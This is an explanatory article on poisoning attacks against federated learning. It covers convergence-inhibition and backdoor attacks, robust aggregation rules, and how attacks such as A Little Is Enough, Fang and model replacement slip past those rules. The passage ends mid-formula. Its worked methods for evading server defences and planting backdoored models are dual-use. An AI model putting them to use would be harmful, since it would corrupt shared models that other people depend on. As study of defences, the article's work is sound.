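# Measuring convergence-inhibition and backdoor attacks on federated learning

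## Federated training and the two goals of an attacker

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. Each owner, called a client, trains a copy of the shared model on its own data and sends only the resulting change in the model's parameters to a central server, which combines the changes and sends out the updated model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had mobile phones in mind, since photos and typed text are often too private or too bulky to collect. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues report in their survey, *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), that Google uses federated learning in its Gboard keyboard and Apple uses it to recognize the phrase "Hey Siri".

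The data never leaves the clients, so the server can judge a client only by the change it submits. An attacker who controls the data or the submitted change of even one client, called a compromised client, can therefore damage the shared model. Attackers have two main goals. A convergence-inhibition attack is meant to lower the model's accuracy on inputs in general; most of the literature calls it untargeted or Byzantine. A backdoor attack is meant to make the model give a chosen wrong output on inputs with a chosen feature, the trigger, while staying accurate on other inputs.

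### One round of training

Avent and colleagues divide a round into five steps. The server first samples some of the eligible clients; a phone may be eligible only while it is idle, charging and on free wi-fi. The sampled clients download the current model. Each client trains the model on its own data and computes a client update, which is the difference between the trained model and the one it downloaded. The server combines the updates with an aggregation rule, applies the result to the shared model, and starts the next round.

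Write w for the model's parameters and Δ₁, …, Δₙ for the n client updates. With a plain average as the aggregation rule, the new model is

w + η · (Δ₁ + … + Δₙ)/n,

where η is the server's learning rate, a number that sets how far the model moves. McMahan and colleagues weighted each client by the number of training examples it held. Many attack studies weight all clients equally, among them Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences. The choice has a security side: under weighting by data size, a client that overstates its number of examples gains influence unless the server caps or checks the figure.

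Three algorithms differ in how much work each client does before it reports to the server. In FedSGD, each client computes a single gradient, the direction in which its error rises fastest, and the server takes one step against the average gradient. FedAvg builds on an observation by McMahan and colleagues that the outcome is the same if each client takes one step against its own gradient and the server averages the resulting models. Each client can then take many steps before the server averages the models.

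FedAvg can reach the same accuracy as FedSGD in fewer rounds. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, an image network needed 626 rounds of FedSGD to reach 99% accuracy when every client held a random mix of digits. FedAvg with five passes over the local data, in batches of ten, needed 20. When most clients held only two digits, FedSGD needed 483 rounds and the same FedAvg setting needed 229. Another FedAvg setting needed 1,000, about twice as many as FedSGD. Local training pulls each client's model towards its own data, so extra local steps save fewer rounds when clients' data differ.

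In FedOpt, described in *Adaptive Federated Optimization* (Reddi, Charles and colleagues, 2020), the server treats the average update as if it were a gradient and passes it to any standard optimiser, such as one with momentum, which carries over part of the previous rounds' movement. FedAvg is the special case in which the clients and the server both use plain gradient descent and η = 1. *On Large-Cohort Training for Federated Learning* (2021) shows that FedSGD is also a special case, in which each client takes one full-batch step.

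In practice, papers use these names inconsistently. Zhang and colleagues set η to 1 in their FedOpt, which makes it FedAvg under a plain average, by an identity from Reddi and colleagues. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) defines the FedSGD gradient on a sampled subset of a client's data, where McMahan and colleagues used all of it. The number of local steps and the value of η describe an experiment better than its label does. They matter here because they affect how many rounds a run needs, and more rounds give an attacker more chances to act.

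### Who the clients are, and how their data differ

The two broad kinds of federation are cross-device and cross-silo. In a cross-device federation, the clients are phones or other small devices. Avent and colleagues give typical orders of magnitude: a population of a million to ten billion devices, 50 to 5,000 of them sampled per round, and 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days. Each device will probably take part only once, and 5% or more of the sampled devices drop out before they report. A cross-silo federation joins two to about a hundred organisations, such as hospitals or banks, which are nearly always available and usually all take part in every round.

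An attacker can take part in training more often when a federation has few clients and all of them train in every round. If one phone in a thousand is compromised and the server samples 50 phones per round, about one round in twenty includes at least one compromised phone. In a federation of ten hospitals, one compromised hospital supplies a tenth of the updates in every round.

Clients also differ in their data. Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) when every client's examples come from the same distribution, as when one big dataset is shuffled and divided among the clients. Otherwise they are non-IID, and Avent and colleagues list several ways this happens. The mix of labels may vary (kangaroos appear in photos from Australia), or the inputs may look different (people write the same letter with different strokes). The same label may apply to different-looking things in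 different places, and the same input may have different labels, as when two people would finish a sentence differently. Some clients also hold far more data than others. Real datasets probably mix all of these differences, while most experiments on artificial splits vary only the mix of labels.

Researchers usually make such a split with the Dirichlet distribution, which generates random ways of dividing a whole into shares. Hsu, Qi and Brown used it in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification* (2019) to divide CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, among 100 clients. Each client received 500 images in its own random mix of classes. The parameter α controls how much the mixes vary, from a single class per client as α approaches zero to the same mix for every client as α approaches infinity.

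Skewed (non-IID) data reduced the model's accuracy even without an attacker. With five of the 100 clients sampled per round and one local pass, FedAvg's accuracy fell to around 35% on highly skewed data, compared with 86.0% for ordinary training on the pooled images. Adding momentum at the server kept it above 75%. Low accuracy on non-IID data therefore doesn't show that an attack succeeded. Attack impact has to be measured as the accuracy lost relative to the same training run without the attack.

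Values of α from different papers are not directly comparable. Hsu and colleagues multiply α by the overall share of each class, so with ten equal classes each class gets a Dirichlet parameter of α/10. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) gives every class the full α and treats α = 0.5 as severe heterogeneity. With ten equal classes, its α = 0.5 gives the same distribution as α = 5 in Hsu and colleagues' scheme.

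A third convention reverses the procedure and divides each class among the clients. *Convergence Analysis of Sequential Federated Learning on Heterogeneous Data* (2023) describes it, and *Recovering Labels from Local Updates in Federated Learning* (2024) uses it. In the 2024 paper, α = 0.05 left clients with only two or three classes, and α = 5 produced a more balanced spread. Unlike the scheme of Hsu and colleagues, this convention also gives clients datasets of different sizes.

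### Combining the updates

In a model with a single parameter, the server might average updates from ten clients, of which nine are honest and send +1 and one is compromised and sends −19. The updates sum to −10, so their mean is −1 and the model moves in the wrong direction, even though nine of the ten clients agreed on the right one. An attacker who knows that the honest updates add up to 9 can produce any mean v by sending 10v − 9.

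Robust aggregation rules are meant to tolerate some malicious updates. The main ones handle the example as follows.

| Rule | How it combines the updates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Adds all values and divides by their number | −1 |
| Median | Takes the middle value | +1 |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the m largest and m smallest values (here m = 1) and averages the rest | +1 |
| Krum | Keeps the one update with the smallest total squared distance to its nearest neighbours | +1 |
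| Multi-Krum | Repeats Krum to collect several updates, here at most five, and averages them | +1 |
| Norm clipping | Shrinks any update longer than a threshold τ to length τ, then averages (here τ = 2) | +0.7 |
| FLTrust | Weights updates by their similarity to one that the server computes on its own small, clean dataset | +1, if the server's own update is +1 |

A real update has one entry per parameter, often millions. The median and trimmed mean work on each entry separately, whereas Krum, clipping and FLTrust treat the update as a whole. The median fails once compromised clients are the majority. The trimmed mean and Krum need an estimate of how many clients are compromised. Krum counts n − m − 2 neighbours for each update, which is seven in the example. Clipping limits the damage but doesn't remove it. In the example, the result for any τ between 1 and 19 is (9 − τ)/10, which is negative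 once τ exceeds 9. FLTrust needs clean data at the server, which an operator who adopted federated learning to avoid collecting data may not have.

Some aggregation rules reduce accuracy even when nobody attacks. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) trained on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients and non-IID data. The mean, the trimmed mean and norm clipping all reached 86.6% accuracy, Multi-Krum 86.2%, the median 84.2% and Krum 46.9%. Krum keeps only one client's update per round, which is harmless when all honest clients send +1 but reduces accuracy when their data differ.

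For the same reason, the example makes the robust rules look more effective than they are. Suppose the nine honest clients instead send −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Their mean and median are still +1. If one compromised client then sends −3, the median and the trimmed mean with m = 1 both drop to 0.5. The attacker has halved the model's progress by sending a value that an honest client also sent. Sending −19 would have had the same effect, so both rules do cap the damage, but the cap depends on how far apart the honest clients' values are. Non-IID data therefore tend to make attacks easier.

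Many federations want to protect clients' privacy with secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates. The server then cannot directly take the median of the individual values or measure the distances between updates.

### The two goals, stated exactly

Shejwalkar and colleagues classify an attacker's goal along three axes. The first is the type of violation. An availability violation makes the model fail on unmodified inputs, degrading service for ordinary users, while an integrity violation makes it fail only on inputs the attacker has prepared. The second axis separates indiscriminate attacks, which target all or most inputs, from discriminate attacks, which target a particular set or class. The third is whether the attacker wants a specific wrong label or will accept any.

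A convergence-inhibition attack is an availability violation that aims to make the model misclassify all or most inputs, with any wrong label. It tries to push main-task accuracy, the share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly, as low as possible. The name is slightly too strong, because an attacked run may still converge, but to a worse model. The drop in accuracy can be small. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of a handwriting model whose accuracy falls from 85% to between 78% and 82%, and they argue that the operator might never notice, because there is no record of the accuracy the model could have reached without the attack.

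In a backdoor attack, the attacker picks a trigger and an output. The attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered test inputs that receive the chosen output, must be high, and main-task accuracy must stay close to what it would have been without the attack. In its simplest form, a backdoor attack is an integrity violation with a specific wrong label. Shejwalkar and colleagues also allow any wrong label, but measuring ASR as defined here requires a chosen one. They also distinguish artificial triggers, which someone must add to the input, from semantic triggers, which occur naturally. A standard example of a semantic backdoor is a model that labels every green car a bird.

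Authors disagree on the terms for these two goals. Avent and colleagues use "targeted" and "backdoor" for the same thing, Khan and colleagues treat backdoors as one kind of targeted attack, and Shejwalkar and colleagues list targeted and backdoor attacks side by side. The definitions are therefore worth testing on cases where they might fail.

Suppose an attacker relabels every 7 as a 1 in the training data of compromised clients. This targeted attack fits neither of the two definitions cleanly. Like a backdoor, it aims for one wrong label on one class, but it works without any change to the test images. Because the standard test set includes 7s, main-task accuracy can fall by up to ten percentage points if the ten digits are equally common. The error rate on 7s describes the attack better than overall accuracy or ASR would. Relabelling every digit d as 9 − d uses the same technique to inhibit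 convergence, so readers cannot tell from the technique alone which goal an experiment tests.

In such cases, a fully successful attack lowers main-task accuracy by roughly p, the share of ordinary inputs that already carry the chosen feature. For a pixel pattern that only the attacker uses, p is zero and the attack is a pure backdoor. For the 7s, p is a tenth. Avent and colleagues point out that an attack on a feature present in every test example is an untargeted attack, whatever the attacker intended, so they describe the two goals as ends of a continuum.

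Shejwalkar and colleagues class a trigger that works on every image as indiscriminate, since any image carrying the pattern will be misread. Convergence inhibition is also indiscriminate, but the two attacks differ on the availability–integrity axis. The trigger attack is a backdoor because people who submit unaltered images still get correct answers and the share p is still zero.

Some backdoor attacks also ruin main-task accuracy. In an extreme case, a ten-class model classifies every input as "bird". If "bird" is the attacker's chosen output, the ASR is 100% and main-task accuracy is 10%. The attacker has failed to meet the second condition for a backdoor, preserving main-task accuracy, and has instead done the damage of a convergence-inhibition attack. A high ASR reported without main-task accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a backdoor attack succeeded.

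Finally, an honest client with a faulty memory chip might send −19. The server cannot tell this from malice, and the word "Byzantine" comes from research on distributed systems in which any component may fail arbitrarily. Avent and colleagues list more ordinary faults, such as a bug that inverts the pixels of a client's images before training. None of these is an attack, because nobody has a goal, but the lost accuracy can be measured in the same way. An aggregation rule that withstands random faults may still fail against an attacker who coordinates clients and studies the rule.

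### What the attacker controls and knows

An attacker can corrupt a client at two points. Data poisoning changes the client's training data, and the client's own software then trains on it as usual. Model poisoning alters the training or the update that the client sends. A model poisoner can send any update that data poisoning can produce, so data poisoning is in effect a special case of model poisoning. It is unclear how much weaker data poisoning is. Avent and colleagues conjectured that model poisoning is provably stronger but knew of no formal result.

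The one-parameter example suggests where the gap comes from. Wrong labels might turn a client's +1 into −1, which leaves the mean at +0.8. An attacker who wants to send −19 would normally have to write that number directly. Shejwalkar and colleagues make the same point with the function max(x, y), whose gradient with respect to either input is 0 or 1 whatever the training data. Tampering with data is easier, though, because it does not require breaking into the device's software, so an attacker may manage it on many more clients.

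Either route can serve either goal, though Zhang and colleagues observe that model poisoning is mostly untargeted and data poisoning mostly targeted. They also list hybrid attacks, which poison a client's data and then manipulate its training or scale up its update. These count as model poisoning under the definitions used here because the attacker must control more than the data.

Attackers differ in what they know, and may or may not have access to the shared model. An attacker who has broken into a client receives the model whenever the server samples that client, though in a cross-device federation this copy soon goes out of date. The attacker may know only the data and updates of the compromised clients, or those of the honest clients too. Flipping the sign of one's own update requires no outside information, but several stronger published attacks require the honest clients' updates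 or a good estimate of them. The −19 in the example also required this knowledge, since the attacker had to know that the honest updates summed to 9.

An attacker can also be offline, poisoning the data once before training starts, or online, adjusting the attack from round to round. Combining this choice with the kind of poisoning and with access to the model gives eight possible attackers. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider only two of them realistic in deployed systems: an offline attacker who poisons data without access to the model, and an online attacker who has access to the model and poisons updates. They reason that anyone able to alter updates already has the model, while an attacker without it has little information for adjusting poisoned data between rounds. Compromised clients may also work together, either within one round or by passing information to clients sampled later.

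Finally, the attacker may know which aggregation rule the server uses. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence under test is called an adaptive attack. For instance, against norm clipping at τ = 2, an adaptive attacker with one client would send −2 rather than −19, because both have the same effect on the result and −2 looks much less suspicious. The attacker could then do more damage only by compromising more clients.

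## How attacks keep the shared model from converging

Papers say a successful convergence-inhibition attack "prevents convergence", a phrase that covers four different outcomes. Three of them can occur in a model with a single parameter, w. Suppose the best value is w = 0, training starts at w = 10, and the honest clients' average update in each round is −0.1w. Without an attack, w shrinks by a tenth per round and falls below 1 after 22 rounds.

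An attacker who reverses the combined update makes w grow by a tenth per round, so the model diverges. An attacker who only halves the combined update slows learning. The parameter w now needs 45 rounds to fall below 1, but it still approaches 0, so extra training makes up for the delay. An attacker who adds 0.05 to every combined update causes a small lasting loss, because w settles at 0.5, where the honest −0.05 and the attacker's +0.05 cancel. Extra training brings it no closer to 0 while the attack continues.

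An attack can also make the model settle at a worse solution. This requires the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) to have several valleys, as it does for neural networks but not in the example. The attacker pushes the model into a shallow valley, and the honest updates then keep it there, even after the attack stops.

Stopping an experiment at a fixed round can make these outcomes hard to tell apart. After 22 rounds, the slowed model in the example is still at 3.2, which could be mistaken for lasting damage.

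### What a convergence guarantee covers

The inventors of robust aggregation rules usually support them with a proof that training still converges when some clients are malicious. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018), in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, work with a definition from the paper that introduced Krum. Let g be the true gradient. The honest clients send noisy estimates of g, f compromised clients send anything they like, and the rule returns F. The rule is (α, f)-Byzantine-resilient if

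⟨E[F], g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α) · ‖g‖² > 0

and if the random variation in F stays within limits set by the honest gradients. E[F] is the average output, ‖g‖ is the length of g, and ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product, which is positive when two vectors point less than 90 degrees apart. A rule that meets this definition moves the model downhill on average, and the model almost surely ends in a region where the gradient is zero.

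The definition assumes that honest clients draw their gradients independently from one distribution, so it doesn't cover non-IID data. A zero gradient is also weak evidence of accuracy, because the gradient is zero at every local minimum of the loss, whether the loss there is high or low. The guarantee therefore rules out divergence but allows slower learning and a worse solution.

Some guarantees also bound the final error. When m of n clients are compromised and each client has N training examples, the error of the trimmed mean is at most of the order of m/(n√N) + 1/√(nN), provided the loss is strongly convex (bowl-shaped with one minimum). Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, point out that this bound ignores constant factors, so 1/√N and 100/√N are of the same order. An attack can therefore raise the error rate a great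 deal without contradicting the theorem.

El Mhamdi and colleagues mainly argue that an attacker can shift a single parameter further when the model has more parameters. If two honest gradients differ by about σ in each of d parameters, the distance between them is about σ√d. A rule that uses only distances cannot distinguish many small differences from one large one, so the attacker can send the average honest gradient with one parameter shifted by something of the order of σ√d. In their tests, the MNIST network had about 80,000 parameters and the CIFAR-10 network had a million, so √d was about 280 and 1,000 respectively. At those sizes, the attacker can move one parameter hundreds of times further than honest clients typically differ on it, while keeping the malicious gradient at an ordinary distance from the honest ones.

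On MNIST, El Mhamdi and colleagues had 27 of 57 clients send such gradients for the first 50 rounds and then stop. Under Krum and under a version of the geometric median (the submitted gradient with the smallest total distance to the others), the model had still not recovered 950 rounds later, so it had clearly settled at a worse solution. With 9 of 39 clients compromised and an initial server learning rate of 1, both rules again ended with an ineffective model. At an initial rate of 0.2, they withstood the attack but learned more slowly. El Mhamdi and colleagues argue that a single compromised client is enough in principle, but the attacker controlled between 23% and 47% of the clients in their experiments.

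Its remedy, Bulyan, uses Krum or a similar rule to select n − 2m of the updates and then, for each parameter, averages the values closest to the median. This filters out single extreme values and reduces the shift an attacker can cause in each parameter to the order of σ/√d. Bulyan needs n ≥ 4m + 3, so it tolerates just under a quarter of clients being compromised. In the tests with 9 of 39 clients compromised, it matched a plain average of the honest gradients.

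### Noise, reversed updates and direction

The main attack families differ in what the compromised clients send. In the table, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the honest updates, computed separately for each parameter.

| Attack | What a compromised client sends | What the attacker uses |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Random numbers | Nothing about other clients |
| Sign flipping | −λ times its own honest update | Its own data |
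| Inner-product manipulation | −ε · μ | The honest mean |
| Fang | Values just past the honest extremes, or a backward step that Krum will select | The aggregation rule, and the honest updates or an estimate of them |
| A Little Is Enough | μ + zσ or μ − zσ | The honest mean and spread, or estimates of them |
| Min-Max and Min-Sum | μ + γp, where p is a harmful direction | The honest updates or an estimate of them |

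Gaussian noise and sign flipping exploit the plain mean, which puts no limit on any one update. Noise is weaker because it has no consistent direction, so it partly cancels out across clients and rounds. Noise large enough to do damage despite this cancellation is easy for a robust rule to discard. Fang and colleagues tested noise that resembled honest updates on a neural network trained on MNIST, with 20 of 100 clients compromised. The error rate changed by no more than one percentage point under Krum, the trimmed mean or the median. Relabelling each digit d as 9 − d had almost as little effect on Krum and the trimmed mean, but it raised the median's error rate from 6% to 16%.

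Sign flipping pushes the model in the opposite direction to the honest updates. If a fraction a of the clients send −λ times the average honest update, the mean update is 1 − a − aλ times the honest average. With a fifth of the clients compromised and λ = 1, that factor is 0.6, so the model still learns, but more slowly. With the same share of compromised clients, the attacker reverses progress only when λ exceeds 4, and updates that large are easy to notice.

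Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, used this idea to attack robust rules. Proofs for those rules often show that the output stays within some distance of the true gradient. As training nears a solution, though, the true gradient shrinks towards zero while the random differences between honest clients remain. An output close to the true gradient can then still point the wrong way, making the inner product negative and moving the model in a direction that increases the loss. Krum's convergence proof excludes this case by assuming that the honest spread is small relative to the gradient. Xie and colleagues observe that this assumption becomes harder to satisfy the better training goes.

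In their example for the median, three honest clients send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which have a mean of 0.1. Two compromised clients send −4 and −2, and the median becomes −0.1. An honest client sent that value, so no filter on individual values would reject it. In the example for Krum, six honest clients send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and three compromised clients all send −0.1. The three copies are at zero distance from one another and close to the two smallest honest values, so Krum selects −0.1, although the honest mean is about 0.22.

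An attacker wants a large ε against the median, to put every malicious value beyond the honest ones, and a small ε against Krum, to keep the malicious values close to the honest ones. Xie and colleagues confirmed this on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, of which 12 were compromised for the median and 11 for Krum. The median failed for every positive ε they tried, and at ε = 0, when the compromised clients sent only zeros, the model stopped making progress. Krum failed at small values of ε and withstood large ones.

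These results also help explain why earlier tests had found both rules robust. Krum's inventors tested it against a very large reversed update, which Krum easily rejects. The median rule's inventors tested it against flipped labels, which probably put malicious values on both sides of the honest ones, where they do little harm.

Fang and colleagues chose the direction systematically. Let u contain +1 for each parameter that would increase in this round without an attack and −1 for each that would decrease. Let w be the model that the server would compute without the attack and w′ the model it computes with it. In every round, the attacker looks for the malicious updates that maximise u · (w − w′), the total movement against the directions in which the parameters would otherwise change. An earlier version of the attack maximised the distance between w and w′ regardless of direction, and it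 was much less effective against the trimmed mean and the median.

In the best attack on those two rules, every compromised client sends a value just below the smallest honest one if the parameter would rise, and just above the largest if it would fall. For Krum, the attacker starts from the current model and moves every parameter by λ against u. If Krum would not select the result, the attacker halves λ and tries again. The other compromised clients send near-copies, which lower the malicious update's distance score.

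An attacker who cannot see the honest updates can estimate them from the compromised clients' own data. Against Krum, this worked almost as well as full knowledge, raising the error rate of the MNIST network from 11% to 75%, compared with 77% under full knowledge. The gap was larger against the trimmed mean, where the error rate rose from 6% to 14% with estimates and to 23% with full knowledge. Not knowing the aggregation rule may weaken an attack more, but the evidence conflicts. Fang and colleagues found that attacks built for one rule harmed others to varying degrees, whereas Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, say the Fang attack has no noticeable impact when the attacker does not know the rule.

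Zhang and colleagues also list the mimic attack, in which every compromised client copies the same honest client's update. The copies are indistinguishable from an honest update, but together they give that client's data too much weight.

### Hiding inside the honest spread

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) questioned an assumption common to the robust rules of the time, that an attacker must make a large change somewhere. In its attack, every compromised client shifts every parameter by the same modest number of standard deviations, z, from the honest mean. *Cronus* (2019) attributes the attack's success to the high dimension of the updates, which El Mhamdi and colleagues also exploited, but by making one huge change to a single parameter. Bulyan's second stage removes isolated extreme values, so it offers little protection against small changes spread across all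 parameters.

The attacker chooses z to capture the median. With n clients and m compromised, a majority is ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ (half the clients plus one, rounded down), so the attacker needs

s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − m

honest clients whose values lie even further out than the malicious ones. The malicious value then sits in the middle of the ranking. If the honest values follow a normal distribution, the attacker can take z up to the point where

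Φ(z) = (n − m − s)/(n − m),

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations above its mean.

The preprint by Baruch and colleagues prints the fraction as (n − s)/n, which counts the compromised clients as part of the honest distribution. A reviewer proposed the corrected form in the published NeurIPS reviews of *A Little Is Enough* (2019), and *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) attributes that form to Baruch and colleagues. For 24 compromised clients out of 50, the preprint has z = 1.75, while the corrected fraction gives 1.43. Zhang and colleagues use an equivalent fraction but misprint the range of malicious values, giving μ − zσ as both the lower and upper end.

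For 50 clients, the corrected formula gives these limits.

| Compromised clients | Honest clients needed, s | (n − m − s)/(n − m) | Largest z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2 | 24/26 ≈ 0.923 | 1.43 |
| 10 | 16 | 24/40 = 0.6 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 21 | 24/45 ≈ 0.533 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 24 | 24/48 = 0.5 | 0 |

Cutting the attacker's share from 48% to 20% reduces the permitted shift to less than a fifth of its size. In a very large federation, a 1% share allows a shift of about 0.013 standard deviations, and a 0.1% share about 0.001. Sending enormous values doesn't get round this limit, since the median caps their effect too. An attack's success with nearly half the clients is therefore little evidence that it would work with 1% of them, at least against rules built on the median.

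Small shifts can still matter because they have the same sign in every round, so the error accumulates. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) attributes the attack's strength to this accumulation. Likewise, the +0.05 in the one-parameter example is harmless in any single round but moves the point where training settles.

This consistency also makes the attack easier to detect. *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) tested a defence that adds up what each client sends over many rounds. The compromised clients' totals drifted steadily away from the honest median until they crossed a threshold and the server excluded them. This also happened when 24 of 50 clients were compromised. The defence needs clients that return round after round, so it suits cross-silo federations but not cross-device ones.

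Some researchers set z by hand rather than using the formula. *FedSECA* (2024) reports that the value computed from client counts was ineffective in a cross-silo test, and uses a value slightly above 1 instead. This makes the test stronger, but the median argument no longer explains why the malicious values should survive.

### Pushing as far as honest distances allow

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr let the honest updates themselves set the size of the shift. Their malicious update is μ + γp. The direction p may be the reverse of the honest mean (scaled to length 1), the reverse of its signs, or −σ, which pushes hardest on the parameters where honest clients disagree most. The attacker fixes p and searches for the largest γ that meets one of two conditions:

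- Min-Max: the malicious update is no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other.
- Min-Sum: the sum of its squared distances to the honest updates is no larger than the largest such sum for any honest update.

The Min-Sum condition is equivalent to requiring that the malicious update be no further from the mean of the honest updates than the furthest honest update is. This follows because the sum of squared distances from any point to the honest updates equals a constant plus the number of honest updates times the squared distance from that point to their mean.

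Neither attack requires the attacker to know the aggregation rule, but both require the rule to be based on each update's distance from the others. The attacker finds γ by trial, starting high, stepping down until the condition holds, then moving up and down in ever smaller steps. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr criticise the Fang attack on Krum for stopping at the first value that works, which may be far below the largest that does.

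With p = −σ, the malicious update has the same form as in A Little Is Enough, but γ doesn't depend on how many clients the attacker controls. For a rough calculation, suppose the model has many parameters and the honest clients' deviations from μ are independent. The squared distance between two honest updates is then about 2S, where S is the sum of σ² over all parameters, and the squared distance between an honest update and the malicious one is about (1 + γ²)S. The malicious update therefore looks no more distant than an honest one as long as γ is at most about 1. This limit is four times the 0.25 that the median formula allows when 10 of 50 clients are compromised. The larger γ is consistent with Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's finding that both attacks reduce the model's accuracy more than A Little Is Enough does in most of their tests.

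*FedReview* (2024) reports that the two attacks were ineffective in practical federated learning, even when the server used no defence. If p is the reverse of the honest mean, the malicious update is the honest mean multiplied by 1 − γ/‖μ‖, where ‖μ‖ is the mean's length. When honest clients agree closely, γ is small compared with ‖μ‖, so the malicious update may still point in the honest direction and only slow learning. Even if the malicious update is reversed, it must be large enough to outweigh the honest ones. Under a plain average with a fifth of the clients compromised, γ must exceed five times ‖μ‖ to reverse the average update. *FedReview* notes that earlier evaluations mostly used gradients or updates from only a few local steps. Longer local training may weaken the attacks by giving honest updates a larger shared component, although differences between clients' data would counteract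 this.

Researchers still use older attacks as tests, even though newer ones exist. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (2026) evaluates its method against sign flipping, label flipping, A Little Is Enough and inner-product manipulation.

### One technique for both goals

Baruch and colleagues kept both of their attacks within the interval from μ − zσ to μ + zσ. Compromised clients inhibit convergence by sending an endpoint of the interval for every parameter. To plant a backdoor, the attacker searches the interval for values that make the model respond to the trigger.

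The search starts from the honest mean and trains a model to minimise

α · (error on the backdoor examples) + (1 − α) · (distance from the starting model).

The distance term divides each parameter's change by zσ and squares it, so the penalty is small inside the interval and grows quickly outside it. The attacker then moves any parameter still outside the interval to the nearest endpoint, and all the compromised clients send the result.

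Baruch and colleagues divided the training data among 51 clients, 12 of which were compromised in the main set-up. In a preliminary test with no defence, they shifted every client's parameters by z standard deviations. Accuracy on MNIST fell from 96.1% to 89.0% at z = 0.5 and to 77.8% at z = 1.5. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 59.6% to 28.4% and 17.5% at the same values of z. They attribute the larger drop on CIFAR-10 to the task being harder, which makes honest clients disagree more and so makes one standard deviation a bigger change.

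In the main CIFAR-10 tests, the convergence attack used z = 1 and about 20% compromised clients, and the backdoor attack used z = 0.2 and 12 compromised clients out of 51. The backdoor's trigger was a bright 5-by-5-pixel square in the upper left corner, and the chosen output was class 0. The paper gives the accuracy losses from the convergence attack as percentages of the original 59.6% accuracy; the table converts them into approximate accuracies.

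| Aggregation rule | Accuracy under the convergence attack | Main-task accuracy with the backdoor | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 43% | 59.1% | 7.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 33% | 55.6% | 80.7% |
| Bulyan | 29% | 51.9% | 84.3% |
| Krum | 20% | 52.5% | 95.1% |

The undefended mean did best in both experiments because it dilutes a small shift among all the clients, while the robust rules tend to select the malicious updates or give them more weight. Krum did worst against the convergence attack because it can adopt a single malicious update whole. Even with 5% of clients compromised, accuracy under Krum fell by a third. But the mean does not outperform the robust rules against large updates, and even small ones can defeat it. In another MNIST test, with z = 1 and α = 0.5, the backdoor succeeded on every triggered image under the mean.

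On MNIST, the same square worked on at least 99.9% of triggered images under all three robust rules and on 36.9% under the mean. Main-task accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Baruch and colleagues also planted backdoors for single training images, without adding a pattern. The model gave the chosen wrong label for the image more than 95% of the time. Main-task accuracy fell by less than a point on MNIST and by 1.2 to 5.4 points on CIFAR-10.

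It is hard to tell how much of the accuracy loss on CIFAR-10 the attacks caused. The 59.6% baseline was measured without an attack or a defence, so the gap to 52.5% under Krum includes any accuracy lost to Krum itself. If the baseline is right, the preprint's claim to plant backdoors in CIFAR-10 models without hurting their accuracy is too strong, because the models with the square trigger were 4 to 8 points below the baseline under the robust rules.

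For 12 compromised clients out of 51, the corrected formula gives a maximum z of about 0.36. The backdoor tests used 0.2, which is within this limit, but the convergence tests used 1 on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 on MNIST, which are far above it. Capturing the median of all the clients therefore cannot explain the damage in the convergence tests. The distance calculation better explains the damage to Krum. At z = 1, a malicious update is about as far from an honest one as two honest ones are from each other, and it is at zero distance from its own copies. Bulyan keeps only 27 of the 51 updates, and if all 12 malicious ones are among them, the formula for its second stage gives a maximum z of about 1.1.

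Reviewers for NeurIPS objected that a few small models and one fixed set-up were not enough to validate an attack. One also noted that the paper didn't say whether the 12 clients knew the honest updates or only estimated them, although one of its main claims was that the attack works without that knowledge. The abstract of the conference version of *A Little Is Enough* adds CIFAR-100, a similar image set with 100 classes. It reports that fewer than 25% of clients could halve accuracy on all three datasets, but that planting a backdoor in the CIFAR-100 model did reduce its accuracy.

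## How backdoors are planted and why they fade

To plant a backdoor, an attacker can have a compromised client train on triggered examples labelled with the chosen output, then send the resulting update as usual. This simple approach mostly fails because the server dilutes the update by averaging it with those of many honest clients, and honest training in later rounds overwrites what is left.

A backdoor has to work on triggered inputs, leave other inputs unaffected, and reach the model through updates that pass any checks the server makes. These conditions conflict. For example, a larger update overcomes dilution by other clients' updates, but it is easier to detect and more likely to reduce the model's ordinary accuracy.

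### Replacing the model in one round

In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues overcame dilution with a technique they call model replacement. Suppose a model with a single parameter, w, has nearly finished training at w = 5, and the server averages the updates of ten clients. The attacker has trained a backdoored copy in which w = 7. If the compromised client sends the true difference, +2, and the nine honest clients send roughly 0, the new model is 5 + 2/10 = 5.2, only a tenth of the way to the backdoored copy. If the compromised client multiplies its update by ten and sends +20, the new model is 5 + 20/10 = 7, the same as the backdoored copy.

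In general, an attacker who wants the server to adopt the model x sends

(n/η) · (x − w),

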